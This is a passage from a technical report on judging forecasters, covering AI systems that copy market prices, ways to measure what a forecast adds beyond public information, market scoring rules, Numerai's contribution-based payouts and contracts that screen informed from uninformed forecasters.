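Good Judgment's own evidence comes from a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions. The company says that an AI forecaster was about as accurate as the market and that its superforecasters did better than both. The AI matched the market because it drew on market forecasts. Before one decision it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. When the cut came, being certain instead of saying 92% improved their Brier score on that question by only 0.0064.

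In November 2026, Good Judgment also compared its superforecasters with Polymarket on 16 US Senate races. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat won the Alaska race, which was still too close to call. About 40% of that gap comes from Iowa, where the winner's chance was 52% according to the superforecasters and 43% on Polymarket. The superforecasters were also more confident than the market about Democrats who won in Ohio and Michigan. These races aren't independent, so a general lean towards the party that did well could have produced much of the lead.

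A new superforecaster round on ForecastBench would answer the objection about old forecasts. The institute promised one for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published any results as of early December. On 19 November, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans, but still cited the July announcement for ForecastBench.

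Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a recent Metaculus comparison in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Individual people still took the top four places. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' earlier large wins as evidence against parity between bots and people, and the newer results undermine that argument.

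### What accuracy with a price can support

Comparing an AI system with a human crowd is circular if the system has access to the crowd's forecast. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a Manifold question about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, so a language model could have found their forecasts in its training data or through a web search. A model that repeats the crowd's probability will get the same score as the crowd, and an evaluator could mistake this for human-level forecasting ability.

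Copying casts more doubt on claims that a system matches a crowd than on claims that it beats one. A system that only copies gets the same score as its source, so one that reliably beats an up-to-date price must be doing something else, even if it is only correcting for the price's past errors. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose that benchmarks measure how much better a system does than the crowd, in which case they would be happy to show it the price.

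There is a good case for letting forecasters use market prices. A price summarises what many people know, so a forecaster trying to be accurate has good reason to use it. Dominus found that the superforecasters on ForecastBench had the market price for all 90 of their market questions, and some mentioned it when explaining their forecasts. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Taking the price away from AI systems but not from people would make the comparison unfair to the AI systems.

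Many users also don't care where a forecast comes from. A company deciding how much stock to order wants the most accurate probability it can get. If an AI system finds the relevant market, checks that its question matches the company's and reports the price, it saves the company some work. The system would be a worse product if it made its own estimate instead and was less accurate as a result.

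This supports the claim that a system's forecasts are accurate enough to use on questions where a market exists. It can also support a comparison with people if the system and the people had the same price and answered the same questions at the same time. ForecastBench currently gives both the same price, although some AI systems can look up newer prices. It does not have both answer the same questions at the same time.

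The institute's own models scored 68.1 with market prices and 51.5 without them, so a good score with prices can come from a model that is nearly useless without them. Such a score doesn't support the claim that a system has found something the traders missed, or show how it would do on a question with no market, such as whether a particular supplier will deliver on time. Withholding prices is one way to test whether a model depends on them.

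Dataset questions already provide some evidence, because they have no market price to copy. The institute reported in July that 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions. Good Judgment had objected in April that developers now know what the questions look like and which sources resolve them, whereas the superforecasters saw them for the first time in 2024. This familiarity may well make the questions easier for AI systems, but it is a different advantage from copying other people's forecasts.

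## Measuring what a forecaster adds to public information

Someone who already has the market price may gain more from an inaccurate forecaster than from an accurate one. Suppose that two independent facts, a and b, affect whether an event happens. Each is favourable (+1) or unfavourable (−1) with equal chance, and the event has probability

0.5 + 0.3a + 0.1b.

The traders in a market know a but not b, so the price is 80% or 20%. A copier repeats the price. A specialist knows only b and says 60% or 40%.

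| a | b | True probability | Market and copier | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| +1 | −1 | 70% | 80% | 40% |
| −1 | +1 | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| −1 | −1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |

The market and the copier have an expected Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). The specialist scores 0.24, barely better than always forecasting 50%. But adding the specialist's forecast to the market price and subtracting 50% gives the true probability in all four cases, which lowers the score to 0.15. The copier's forecast can't improve on the price. A forecaster's marginal contribution is how much its forecast improves the score when combined with public information, so the specialist contributes 0.01 and the copier contributes zero.

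### Subtracting the market's score

If all forecasters answer the same questions, ranking them by their lead over the market (the market's Brier score minus their own) gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score alone. The market's score is the same for everyone, so subtracting it changes nothing. The ranking therefore fails to identify the specialist, whose lead of −0.08 is below the copier's lead of zero.

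*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. In the July 2024 round, the market scored 0.069, better than all 130 model configurations. Ranking the configurations by their score relative to the market therefore mostly favored those that stayed close to the market price. Of the top 15, 14 had that price in their prompts.

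When forecasters answer different questions, subtracting the market's score changes their ranking by correcting for differences in difficulty. It still doesn't measure what each forecaster adds to public information.

### Regressing outcomes on the price and the forecast

A better method is to fit a regression that predicts the outcome (1 or 0) from the market price m and the forecast f together:

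expected outcome = β₀ + β₁m + β₂f.

If β₂ is zero, the price already contains everything useful in the forecast, and economists say that the price encompasses it. For the specialist, the best fit is β₀ = −0.5, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 1, the combination that gave the true probabilities. (A version based on log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is often used for yes/no events. Its coefficients here are 1.10 on the price and 1.66 on the specialist.)

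The regression has no unique estimate for an exact copier, since any β₁ and β₂ that add up to 1 fit equally well. If the copier randomly moves each price up or down by one percentage point, the estimate is unique but very imprecise. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of β₂ is about 1.3, compared with 0.12 for the specialist, so such a copier could easily get a larger coefficient than the specialist by luck.

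The size of the coefficient is also hard to interpret. A specialist who timidly said 55% and 45% instead of 60% and 40% would have a coefficient of 2 despite having the same knowledge, and one who reported b backwards would have a coefficient of −1.

In practice, the coefficient is too noisy to rank individual forecasters. Vaticinus Research split each round's questions in half at random and ranked the models on each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.22 when based on the coefficient and 0.87 when based on the Brier score.

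### Weights that add up to one

Many studies replace the regression with a weighted average, m + λ(f − m), in which the weights on the two forecasts add up to one. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the largest possible improvement in the Brier score. With d = f − m for the disagreement and e = m − y for the market's error, where y is the outcome, it is

(average of d × e)² ÷ (average of d²).

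In the example this is 0.01² ÷ 0.10 = 0.001, at λ = 0.1. The average scores 0.159, not 0.15, and captures only a tenth of what the specialist could add. More weight on the specialist adds some of b but removes some of a, because the specialist's forecasts don't depend on a. A forecaster with a good deal of new information can therefore get a small weight in such an average.

Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, used weights of this kind on the log-odds scale to test football models on 19 seasons of Italy's Serie A. A model based on teams' past goals got a weight of 0.000 when combined with the bookmakers' closing odds. A model based on shots on target also got 0.000 when combined with the closing odds, but it got 0.35 when combined with the goals model. A model's weight thus depended on what the other forecast already contained.

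The closing odds implied probabilities that were slightly too moderate, and the goals model's probabilities were even more moderate. Giving the model weight would have made the combined forecast worse for that reason alone, so the model might have made a small contribution that a regression with free weights would detect, even though its weight here was zero. When Pitcan allowed negative weights, the best value was −0.225, which made the combined forecast more extreme than the odds. The improvement on later matches was too small to distinguish from chance.

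### The gain in likelihood

Another measure asks how much better the regression fits when it includes the forecast. The tester fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the price, then a second one that also includes the log-odds of the forecast. Each regression gives a probability to every outcome that occurred, and LL is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. Over N questions,

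likelihood gain = (LL with price and forecast − LL with price alone) ÷ N.

The gain is measured in nats, like the logarithmic score. It is 0.032 nats per question for the specialist and zero for the copier. An exact copier's coefficient is undefined, but this doesn't affect the gain because no choice of coefficient improves the fit.

Adding a useless forecast to a regression nearly always improves the fit to past data, by an average of 1/(2N) nats for N questions. With 28 questions, that is 0.018 nats, more than half the specialist's true gain. The tester can subtract 1/(2N) from the measured gain, or fit the regressions on half the questions and measure the gain on the other half.

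The likelihood gain measures the information in a forecast, however badly the forecaster presents it, so the specialist who reports b backwards also gets 0.032. The Brier score is also useful to anyone who plans to use the forecasts as they stand. The gain is even less reliable than the regression coefficient for ranking individuals. In the split-half test, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.09. Vaticinus Research therefore uses the gain only for averages over groups of forecasters.

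### Adding or removing one member

Organisations that publish a combined forecast, or ensemble, often want to know how much each member contributes. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) proposes two measures. The simpler one is the ensemble's score with all its members minus its score without member i, using a score where higher is better.

The other adapts the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It averages the improvement from adding member i to every possible group S of the other members:

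value of i = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! ÷ ((n − 1)!(n − 1))] × (score of S with i − score of S),

where n is the number of members in the full ensemble and s the number in S. The sum leaves out the empty group, because an ensemble without members makes no forecast to score.

Both measures depend heavily on how the ensemble combines its members. The table gives the example's values as improvements in the Brier score, so a positive number means a better score.

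| Calculation | Copier | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Add to the market, plain average | 0 | −0.015 |
| Remove from a trio with the market, plain average | +0.011 | −0.004 |
| Remove from the trio, best combination | 0 | +0.010 |
| Shapley value in the trio, best combination | +0.023 | +0.010 |

A plain average of the price and the specialist's forecast scores 0.175, worse than the price alone, because it gives the specialist far too much weight. Adding the copier to this average makes the copier appear useful, because the market's information then gets two thirds of the weight instead of half. This effect disappears when the weights are chosen freely to give the best score.

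The Shapley value favours the copier even when the forecasts are combined in the best way. One of the groups used to calculate it contains only the specialist, and adding the copier to that group brings in all the information in the market price. This is a reasonable way to share credit among equals, but it measures what a forecaster adds to public information only if every group includes the market price.

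Kim and colleagues applied their measures to forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. In one week of December 2021, the least accurate of nine models for Massachusetts was the most valuable to the ensemble. It forecast far too many deaths while all the others forecast too few, so it moved the average in the right direction. In a single week, an error that offsets other models' errors can look like knowledge, so it makes sense to average over many weeks. Over the whole year, the more accurate models were generally more valuable.

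In a national comparison of ten models over 109 weeks, removing any one of five models would have improved the plain average. The most accurate model again wasn't the most valuable, but it came second. The R package *modelimportance* (2026) calculates measures of this kind.

### Contribution weights

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, use the removal measure to decide whom to listen to. They score the crowd's plain average on each event from 0 to 100, which for a yes/no event is 100 × (1 − Brier score). Forecaster j's contribution is

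C<sub>j</sub> = the average, over the events j answered, of (crowd's score − crowd's score without j).

They then drop everyone whose contribution isn't positive and weight the rest in proportion to C<sub>j</sub>. Forecasters score highest when they are right and the majority is wrong.

In a crowd made up of the market, the copier and the specialist, the contributions are 1.06, 1.06 and −0.44. The method drops the specialist, leaving only the market price. In a crowd of the specialist and nine people who all report the price, the specialist has a positive contribution of 0.1. Each of the nine contributes only about 0.001, since removing any one of them hardly matters. The specialist therefore gets 90% of the weight, and the combined forecast scores 0.223, much worse than the 0.159 for a plain average of the ten.

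Real crowds contain fewer exact duplicates, and the method has done well on them. Budescu and Chen tested it on forecasts of current events from 1,233 volunteers and found that their weights beat both a plain average and weights based on each person's own accuracy. They replicated this with economic forecasts from a European Central Bank survey, and Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) report further support from a multi-year geopolitical tournament. These results show that the weights can improve a crowd's average, but not that the people with the most weight know things that a market price would not have reflected.

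### The AIA Forecaster beside the market

In November 2025, Alur and colleagues tested whether their AI system's forecasts added information to market prices on two sets of questions. They combined the forecasts and prices in a weighted average, using nonnegative weights that summed to one, and scored each question with weights fitted on the others.

| Questions | System's Brier score | Market's Brier score | System's weight (95% interval) | Combined Brier score |
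|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.079 |
| 1,610 harder ones | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.106 |

On the ForecastBench questions, the combination scored slightly worse than the system alone, and Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added nothing to the system's forecasts. That may be because the system had already used the price. Elsewhere they report that the system scored 0.085 on these questions without the price and 0.075 with it, and the second score matches the one in the table. The interval for the weight is also very wide.

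The harder questions, where the combination improved on the price by 0.005, are better evidence of a contribution. The improvement could be larger with unrestricted weights, as the specialist's case shows.

The 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each asked about on five dates, so the interval is too narrow if calculated as though the questions were independent. The comparison is also with the raw price, so part of the 0.005 could come from correcting the market's systematic errors.

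### A preprint that finds almost no contribution

The June 2026 preprint by Vaticinus Research reaches a much more negative conclusion about frontier language models. It covers 342 model configurations, from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 series, on ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026. After the correction for chance, the average likelihood gain over the market price was 0.0012 nats, about a twenty-seventh of the specialist's. The models' average gain didn't rise with newer releases.

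Little is known about the author. The preprint names no individuals. Vaticinus advertises its forecasting engine on a website that cites the preprint as proof that the field measures skill wrongly. The preprint does disclose that its authors develop forecasting systems. It uses public data and says the code is available, so others can check the calculations.

The average gain for models released in 2026 is −0.0024. A true contribution can't be negative on this measure, because the regression can always give the forecast zero weight. The negative figure must therefore come from chance or an imperfect correction. The downward trend that the preprint reports may have the same explanation. Only the finding that the average is close to zero seems secure.

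The preprint applies the measure to superforecasters to show that it can detect a contribution when there is one. Their average gain was 0.091 nats, about 75 times the models' average. The superforecasters' figure comes from 23 people and 56 questions in a single round in July 2024. On those questions, the gap between superforecasters and models was 0.087 nats, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.177, so the true gap could be close to zero.

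Part of the superforecasters' apparent knowledge may also be newer public information. The preprint appears to compare them with the older price supplied with the questions, and reports that their median forecast beat that price by 0.044 in Brier score. On nearly the same questions, Dominus found that their lead over the price on the due date was only 0.017.

Most of the models in the preprint couldn't do their own research. Outside teams' systems, many of which had search tools, averaged a higher gain, 0.0040 nats, but this falls to about zero if their best round is excluded. The preprint therefore doesn't contradict Alur and colleagues, whose system relied heavily on search.

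### Evidence for and against

Tiwari and colleagues did find that models without search can improve on existing forecasts when combined with them. They combined forecasts from four open models with those of markets, forecasting crowds and statistical methods on 4,974 questions. The best model alone scored 0.0946 (lower is better), and the existing forecasts scored 0.0757 after correction for their past errors. The combination scored 0.0732, an improvement of 0.0025 over the corrected forecasts, with an interval from 0.0014 to 0.0037. Simple recalibration is unlikely to explain much of this improvement, because the existing forecasts had already been corrected.

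If the whole improvement came from new information, it would be worth at least 0.005 nats per question, about four times the average in the June preprint. The two studies don't measure quite the same thing, because the preprint tests one model at a time, whereas Tiwari and colleagues pool four, with weights that vary by source. Tiwari and colleagues also produced the model forecasts after the events, so some outcomes could have leaked into the training data, even though every question came at least a month after those data were supposed to end.

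The improvement came mostly where fewer people had contributed to the existing forecast. It was 0.0037 on Manifold, where people bet with play money, and 0.0004 on Polymarket, which isn't distinguishable from zero. The models' combined weight fell from 0.20 on the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation to 0.03 on the quarter with the most. This fits the idea that a model can add little to a busy market's forecast, though busy markets may differ in other ways.

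Showing the models the existing forecast, the price, made their own forecasts more accurate but cut the gain from combining them with the price by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. A model that has seen the price is more useful to someone who has no other forecast, but less useful to someone who already has the price.

In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) also found that models do best when the market price reflects the least information. They tested ten models with web search on 150 markets at five points in each market's life. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the price at the start (skill of 0.17) but was far behind it by the end (−0.83). When the model disagreed with the price by more than 20 percentage points, it beat the price in 81% of 68 cases where the price was between 40% and 60%, but in only 20% of 81 cases where the price was below 10% or above 90%. Lee and colleagues give no margins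 of error, and some of these cases are repeated forecasts on the same market.

*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports that adding a language model's forecast to the market price improved predictions on "mention markets", where people bet on whether someone will use a particular word. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, found the opposite on 144 questions from the markets Polymarket and Kalshi. Two blends of model and market scored 0.189 and 0.179, both worse than the market's 0.176 (lower is better). A blend that loses to the market doesn't prove that the model's forecast contained no new information, since a plain average with the specialist's forecast loses too.

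### How many questions it takes

The likelihood gain gives a simple estimate of the sample needed. If a forecast adds nothing, 2N times the measured gain approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold, 2N times the true gain has to be about 7.85. The number of resolved questions needed is therefore

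N ≈ 3.9 ÷ true gain.

| Contribution | Gain in nats | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the June 2026 preprint | 0.091 | 43 |
| Specialist in the example | 0.032 | 120 |
| Minimum implied by Tiwari and colleagues | 0.005 | 780 |
| Average model in the June 2026 preprint | 0.0012 | 3,300 |

Comparing Brier scores with and without the forecast takes more data. Detecting the specialist this way would take about 470 questions instead of 120, even if the tester knew the best combination in advance. Tiwari and colleagues repeated their comparison on 1,173 later questions and found an improvement of 0.0023, nearly as large as before, but the interval included zero. If the true improvement was the same as in the first set, a sample this large had slightly less than an even chance of detecting it.

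All these figures assume independent questions. Asking about one market on five dates doesn't provide five independent outcomes, and neither does asking five models about the same event. The June preprint draws on 370,972 forecasts, but all the models in a round answered the same questions. In 2026, a round had about 40 to 100 resolved market questions. With so few, a test has an 80% chance of detecting one model's contribution only if the model adds at least 0.04 to 0.1 nats, which is more than the specialist adds.

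## Payments that reward only new information

An organiser who wants new information can pay for it directly, so that a forecaster who only repeats the public forecast earns nothing.

### Paying for the change in a forecast

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed the best-known method, the market scoring rule. There is one public forecast, which anyone can change at any time. After the outcome is known, each person who changed the forecast gets

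payment = score of their report − score of the report before it.

The score can be any proper score, with the sign set so that higher is better. A copier leaves the forecast unchanged, so the two scores are equal and the payment is zero whatever the outcome.

Take the earlier example in which a market knows fact a but not fact b. The price is 80%, and a specialist who knows that b is favourable can work out that the true probability is 90%. Under the Brier score, moving the forecast from 80% to 90% gains 0.03 if the event happens and loses 0.17 if it doesn't. The expected gain is

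0.9 × 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.01.

If b is unfavourable, moving the forecast from 80% to 70% also gains 0.01 on average. The specialist's expected payment therefore equals its marginal contribution.

Forecasters do best by reporting honestly, because they can't change the previous report and can only try to maximise the score of their own. But they have to combine their knowledge with the market's forecast themselves. A specialist who replaced that forecast with its own 60% or 40% would lose 0.08 on average. A copier who moves the forecast up or down one percentage point at random to look active loses 0.0001 on average.

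The organiser's bill doesn't grow with the number of forecasters. Each forecaster's score is added to their own payment and deducted from the next forecaster's, so the total is the last score minus the first. Hanson (2007) uses this to bound the cost in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. If the forecast starts at 50%, the total under the Brier score can't exceed 0.25. Forecasters have to deposit in advance any money they might lose, which is 0.17 in the example.

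This subsidy solves a problem with ordinary betting markets. If one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows they lack that information, nobody will bet against that person, so the price never reflects the information. Under a market scoring rule, the organiser always takes the other side of the bet. The specialist's move from 80% to 90% is equivalent to buying a contract that pays 0.20 if the event happens, at an average price of 85% of face value.

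Hanson prefers the logarithmic version for questions that depend on each other. Someone who knows only how Monday's weather affects Tuesday's can bet on rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday without changing the forecast for Monday. No other scoring rule has this property when there are three or more possible outcomes.

### Waiting, bluffing and copying elsewhere

A market scoring rule pays for information that the current forecast doesn't reflect, even if that information is public. The first person to update the forecast after a central bank's announcement gains, although everyone can read the announcement. Someone who only corrects the forecast's past errors also gains. For example, changing a forecast from 70% to 40% gains 0.09 on average if such events happen 40% of the time.

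The order of reports also matters. If two specialists both know b, the first to report gets 0.01 and the other gets nothing. In other cases, reporting later earns more. Suppose an event happens only if two fair coins both land heads, and two forecasters have each seen one coin. The forecast starts at 25%. The first forecaster moves it to 50% or 0%, gaining 0.0625 on average. The second can infer the first coin's result from that report and settle the question, gaining 0.125 on average. The second forecaster earns twice as much for equal knowledge, so both have a reason to wait. The forecast may then stay uninformative until just before the question closes.

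Misleading other traders can also be profitable. Suppose a trader knows that the true probability is 90% but moves the price from 80% down to 70%, for an expected loss of 0.03. Another trader treats the drop as evidence against the event and moves the price to 60%. The first trader then moves it to 90% for an expected gain of 0.09, ending with 0.06 instead of the 0.01 from an honest report. The extra 0.05 comes from the trader who was fooled. If nobody reacts to the false report, the first trader still ends with 0.01, and does worse than with an honest report only if someone else corrects the price first.

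Hanson argues that if a scoring rule keeps paying people, even those who are tempted to lie along the way should eventually reach common estimates. The argument assumes idealised traders who can keep reporting, so it is less reassuring for a question with a deadline. Hanson also admits that theory has not been a completely reliable guide to how people exchange opinions.

Anyone can see the current forecast, so a market scoring rule can't stop people from using it elsewhere. If a second market is still at 80%, a copier can move it to 90% and earn the same 0.01 as the specialist. A copier can also submit the 90% to a benchmark that ranks forecasters by Brier score.

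### Numerai's payments for contribution

Numerai, which runs a hedge fund, has paid for contribution on a large scale. Participants in its tournament receive disguised stock market data and submit predictions for each stock. Numerai combines these predictions into its Meta Model, which the fund uses to trade.

Participants can stake NMR, Numerai's cryptocurrency, on their own submissions. Numerai pays them more NMR for a good score and destroys some or all of the stake for a bad one. Numerai's *Staking* explains that random submissions sometimes score well, so the company wants evidence that participants believe in their predictions. The Meta Model is an average of submissions weighted by stake, so those without a stake have no influence on it.

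Since 6 November 2026, the payout on a submission to the main tournament has been

stake × (8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC),

with gains limited to 200% of the stake and losses to 100%. Numerai's *Scoring* defines NCORR as the submission's correlation with a measure of later stock returns, and NMMC as its contribution to the Meta Model. For both, Numerai first removes the part of the submission that certain common factors explain. A participant who stakes 10 NMR and gets an NCORR of 0.02 and an NMMC of 0.005 earns 3.2 NMR, half from each part.

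Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* describes the basic calculation:

1. Rank the submission's predictions and rescale them to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Do the same for the Meta Model.
2. Subtract the part of the submission that the Meta Model explains.
3. Multiply what remains by the actual results, stock by stock, and average.

A copy of the Meta Model has nothing left after the second step, so its contribution is zero, but it still earns the correlation part of the payout. Participants in the main tournament can't copy the Meta Model directly because Numerai doesn't publish it.

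Because of the rescaling, forecasters can increase their contribution by leaving out information the Meta Model already contains. Suppose, in the example with two facts, that the Meta Model contains only a. The specialist, who submits b, gets a contribution of 0.1. A forecaster who knows both facts and submits the true probabilities gets only 0.03, because most of the variation in that submission comes from a. By leaving a out, this forecaster could also get 0.1. Payment for contribution alone would therefore encourage people to leave out such information, even if their predictions became less accurate. Numerai's *A New Data Science Competition Where Being Different Pays* advised participants to penalise similarity to common models when building their own. The payment for correlation creates an opposing incentive.

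### How the formula changed

Numerai's early tournament had a simpler rule against copying, which made a submission eligible for payment only if it was uncorrelated with those already submitted. When Numerai published the code for this and other checks, it admitted that they were "sometimes gameable". It later paid people for how well their predictions matched the market, and found that many submitted nearly the same model. The company said that only the first one or two of 1,000 similar submissions were really useful, and it introduced payment for contribution to correct this.

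In *MMC*, a forum post on the payout details, Numerai announced that the new payments would replace a bonus for leaderboard places. A main reason was that a bad actor could game the bonus to guarantee high payouts. Numerai then switched to another measure, True Contribution, but returned to MMC in 2024. In a notice reproduced in *Analysis of Numerai Changing Data and Staking Rules* (2024), the company said it returned because MMC was more stable, participants could calculate it themselves, and the company's own performance had been most stable when it paid for MMC.

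| In force from | Weight on correlation | Weight on contribution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2024 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 January 2026 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 28 August 2026 | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| 6 November 2026 | 8 | 32 | 4 |

The weights have grown, but contribution has always counted for three to five times as much as correlation. Part of the growth comes from a new staking system. Until August, one stake covered 24 overlapping rounds, but participants now stake separately on each of 64. The scores also changed, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

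Starting with the round that opened on 14 November, Numerai also planned to reduce payouts for models whose predictions change a lot between rounds. A model with no history would keep only about 0.025% of its earnings, so nobody could profit by constantly starting new models.

### Duplicate accounts and copied models

Numerai doesn't ban copying. Numerai's *Models* says that the company gives away its benchmark models' predictions every round, and that anyone may submit and stake on them. Participants can also buy predictions from each other on an independent marketplace. Each person has one account, but a new user can enter up to 250 models and a top-ranked user can enter up to 2,000.

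Submitting the same predictions many times brings no advantage, because the payout is proportional to the stake. Users in the forum thread *Impact of submitting identical predictions on MMC* explain that five copies staked with 20 NMR each get the same score as one submission staked with 100 NMR. They were discussing older versions of the scores, but the same arithmetic applies to the current formula.

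Copying by someone else reduces the original's score, but only slightly if the stakes are small. In the two-fact example, if the specialist's predictions make up 1% of the Meta Model, they score 0.097. If a copier doubles this to 2%, both score 0.094. The score falls to zero when b makes up 25%, because a Meta Model with three parts a to one part b already combines the two facts in the best proportions. Any further stake on b makes the score negative.

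A copier at Numerai can therefore earn as much per NMR as the person who did the research, whereas under a market scoring rule the second person to report the same information gets nothing. Numerai's payments discourage many people from submitting the same predictions, but they don't discourage copying a good model that few people use.

CrunchDAO, another company that runs prediction contests, takes a stricter approach in some of them. Its *Duplicate Predictions* describes a check that compares all the models from one user or team. If two have a correlation above 95%, only the better one can win a prize. This fixed limit is easy to explain, but a copy with enough noise to lower the correlation to 94% would pass.

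Outsiders can't easily tell how well Numerai's payments work. Numerai's *FAQ* says the company doesn't disclose the fund's performance, so outsiders have only the company's word that paying for MMC gave the most stable results.

### Contracts that an uninformed forecaster should refuse

Numerai said in *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only* that it hoped people who didn't believe they contributed anything would stop staking. More generally, economists have studied whether a client who can't judge forecasters can offer a contract that every informed forecaster accepts and every uninformed one refuses.

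Olszewski and Sandroni proved in *Contracts and uncertainty* (2007) that uninformed forecasters will accept any contract that informed forecasters always accept. This result assumes that informed forecasters know the true probabilities, and that those probabilities could be anything.

A simple contract shows why. The client pays a fee, and the forecaster names an outcome it says will not happen. If that outcome happens, the forecaster pays a penalty of 20. Suppose the only outcomes are rain and no rain. An informed forecaster that knows the chance of rain is 50% expects to pay 10, so it will accept only if the fee is at least 10. But then an uninformed forecaster can toss a coin to choose which outcome to name. It pays the penalty half the time, whatever the chance of rain, and on average at least breaks even.

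The general proof uses the same minimax argument as the theorem on pass-or-fail tests. Let V(p, r) be the expected payment when the true probabilities are p and the forecaster chooses its report from the distribution r. Informed forecasters accept whatever p is, so for every p some report has an expected payment of at least zero. By the minimax theorem,

max<sub>r</sub> min<sub>p</sub> V(p, r) = min<sub>p</sub> max<sub>r</sub> V(p, r) ≥ 0.

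The left side is the most that an uninformed forecaster can guarantee by randomising, so even one who considers only the worst case has no reason to refuse the contract. This result assumes that neither side knows how likely the different values of p are. When both sides do know, contracts can often separate informed forecasters from uninformed ones.

### Restricting what the informed forecaster might know

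*Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011) shows that a client can screen forecasters if it can rule out some probabilities. Suppose the chance of rain is either 75% or 25%, and an informed forecaster knows which. The client pays a fee of 7, and the forecaster names an outcome, rain or no rain, and pays 20 if it occurs. An informed forecaster names the less likely outcome, so it expects to pay 0.25 × 20 = 5 and gain 2 overall. An uninformed forecaster who considers the two cases equally likely expects to pay 10 whichever outcome it names, and so to lose 3 overall.

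This works because the probability cannot be 50%, the average of its two possible values. If it could, the client would also have to attract an informed forecaster who knew the chance was 50%, and the fee would have to rise to 10.

Babaioff and colleagues argue that the client loses little by excluding a forecaster who can only confirm the 50% that the client would have assumed anyway. That forecaster knows the true probability, but the knowledge doesn't help with any decision. When the paper's conditions for screening fail, an informed forecaster may not be worth hiring.

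### Expertise as the ability to learn

In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) instead define expertise as the ability to do research after accepting the contract and before making a forecast, an ability that a charlatan lacks. Their expert may start out knowing no more than anyone else. Whitmeyer and Zhang cite evidence from geopolitical forecasting tournaments that people who made more revisions to their forecasts also looked up more information and became more accurate over time, although their initial forecasts were no better than other people's.

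Their contract is the one with a fee and a penalty. Suppose again that one of two models is true, one giving a 75% chance of rain and the other 25%. The expert can run a pilot study, which points to the correct model with probability 3/4. After the study, the expert names the outcome that is less likely under the indicated model.

That outcome can happen in two ways. The study may be right and the unlikely outcome may happen anyway, with probability 3/4 × 1/4, or the study may be wrong and the true model's likely outcome may happen, with probability 1/4 × 3/4. The total probability is 3/8. Without the study, a forecaster who considers the models equally likely pays the penalty with probability 1/2.

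Now suppose the study costs 1, the penalty is 20 and the fee is 9.6. At even odds, the expert expects to net

9.6 − 20 × 3/8 − 1 = 1.1,

while the charlatan expects 9.6 − 20 × 1/2 = −0.4 and refuses. They have the same beliefs and the same contract, and differ only in what they can find out. Even a charlatan who considers only the worst case can't do better than toss a coin and lose 0.4 on average. The 2007 theorem doesn't apply, because research lets the client pay less than 10 without driving the expert away.

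The penalty has to be large enough to make research worthwhile. The research costs 1 and reduces the chance of paying the penalty by 1/8, so with a penalty below 8 it would, on average, save less than it costs.

### Why confident charlatans still accept

A charlatan who leans towards one of the models expects to pay the penalty less often. The table shows how the expected payoffs depend on the forecaster's beliefs before any research.

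| Probability given to the likelier model | Chance of penalty without research | Charlatan's expected payoff | Expert's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| 54% | 0.48 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The charlatan refuses the contract only if its least likely outcome has a probability above 0.48. The contract therefore deters people who know they are ignorant, but not people who are wrongly confident. The expert in the last row also accepts but does no research, because it would name the same outcome even if the study supported the other model. Paying for the study would only lower its expected payoff from 3.6 to 2.6.

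The client can deter more charlatans by lowering the fee, but not below 8.5, where an expert at even odds just breaks even. At that fee, a charlatan refuses if they give the less likely outcome a probability above 0.425. Raising the penalty to 200 and the fee to 76 lowers this threshold to 0.38. However large the penalty, the threshold can't fall below 0.375, the probability that an expert at even odds gives to the less likely outcome after the study. A charlatan who starts out that confident expects the same payoff as an expert who has finished the study, without paying for it.

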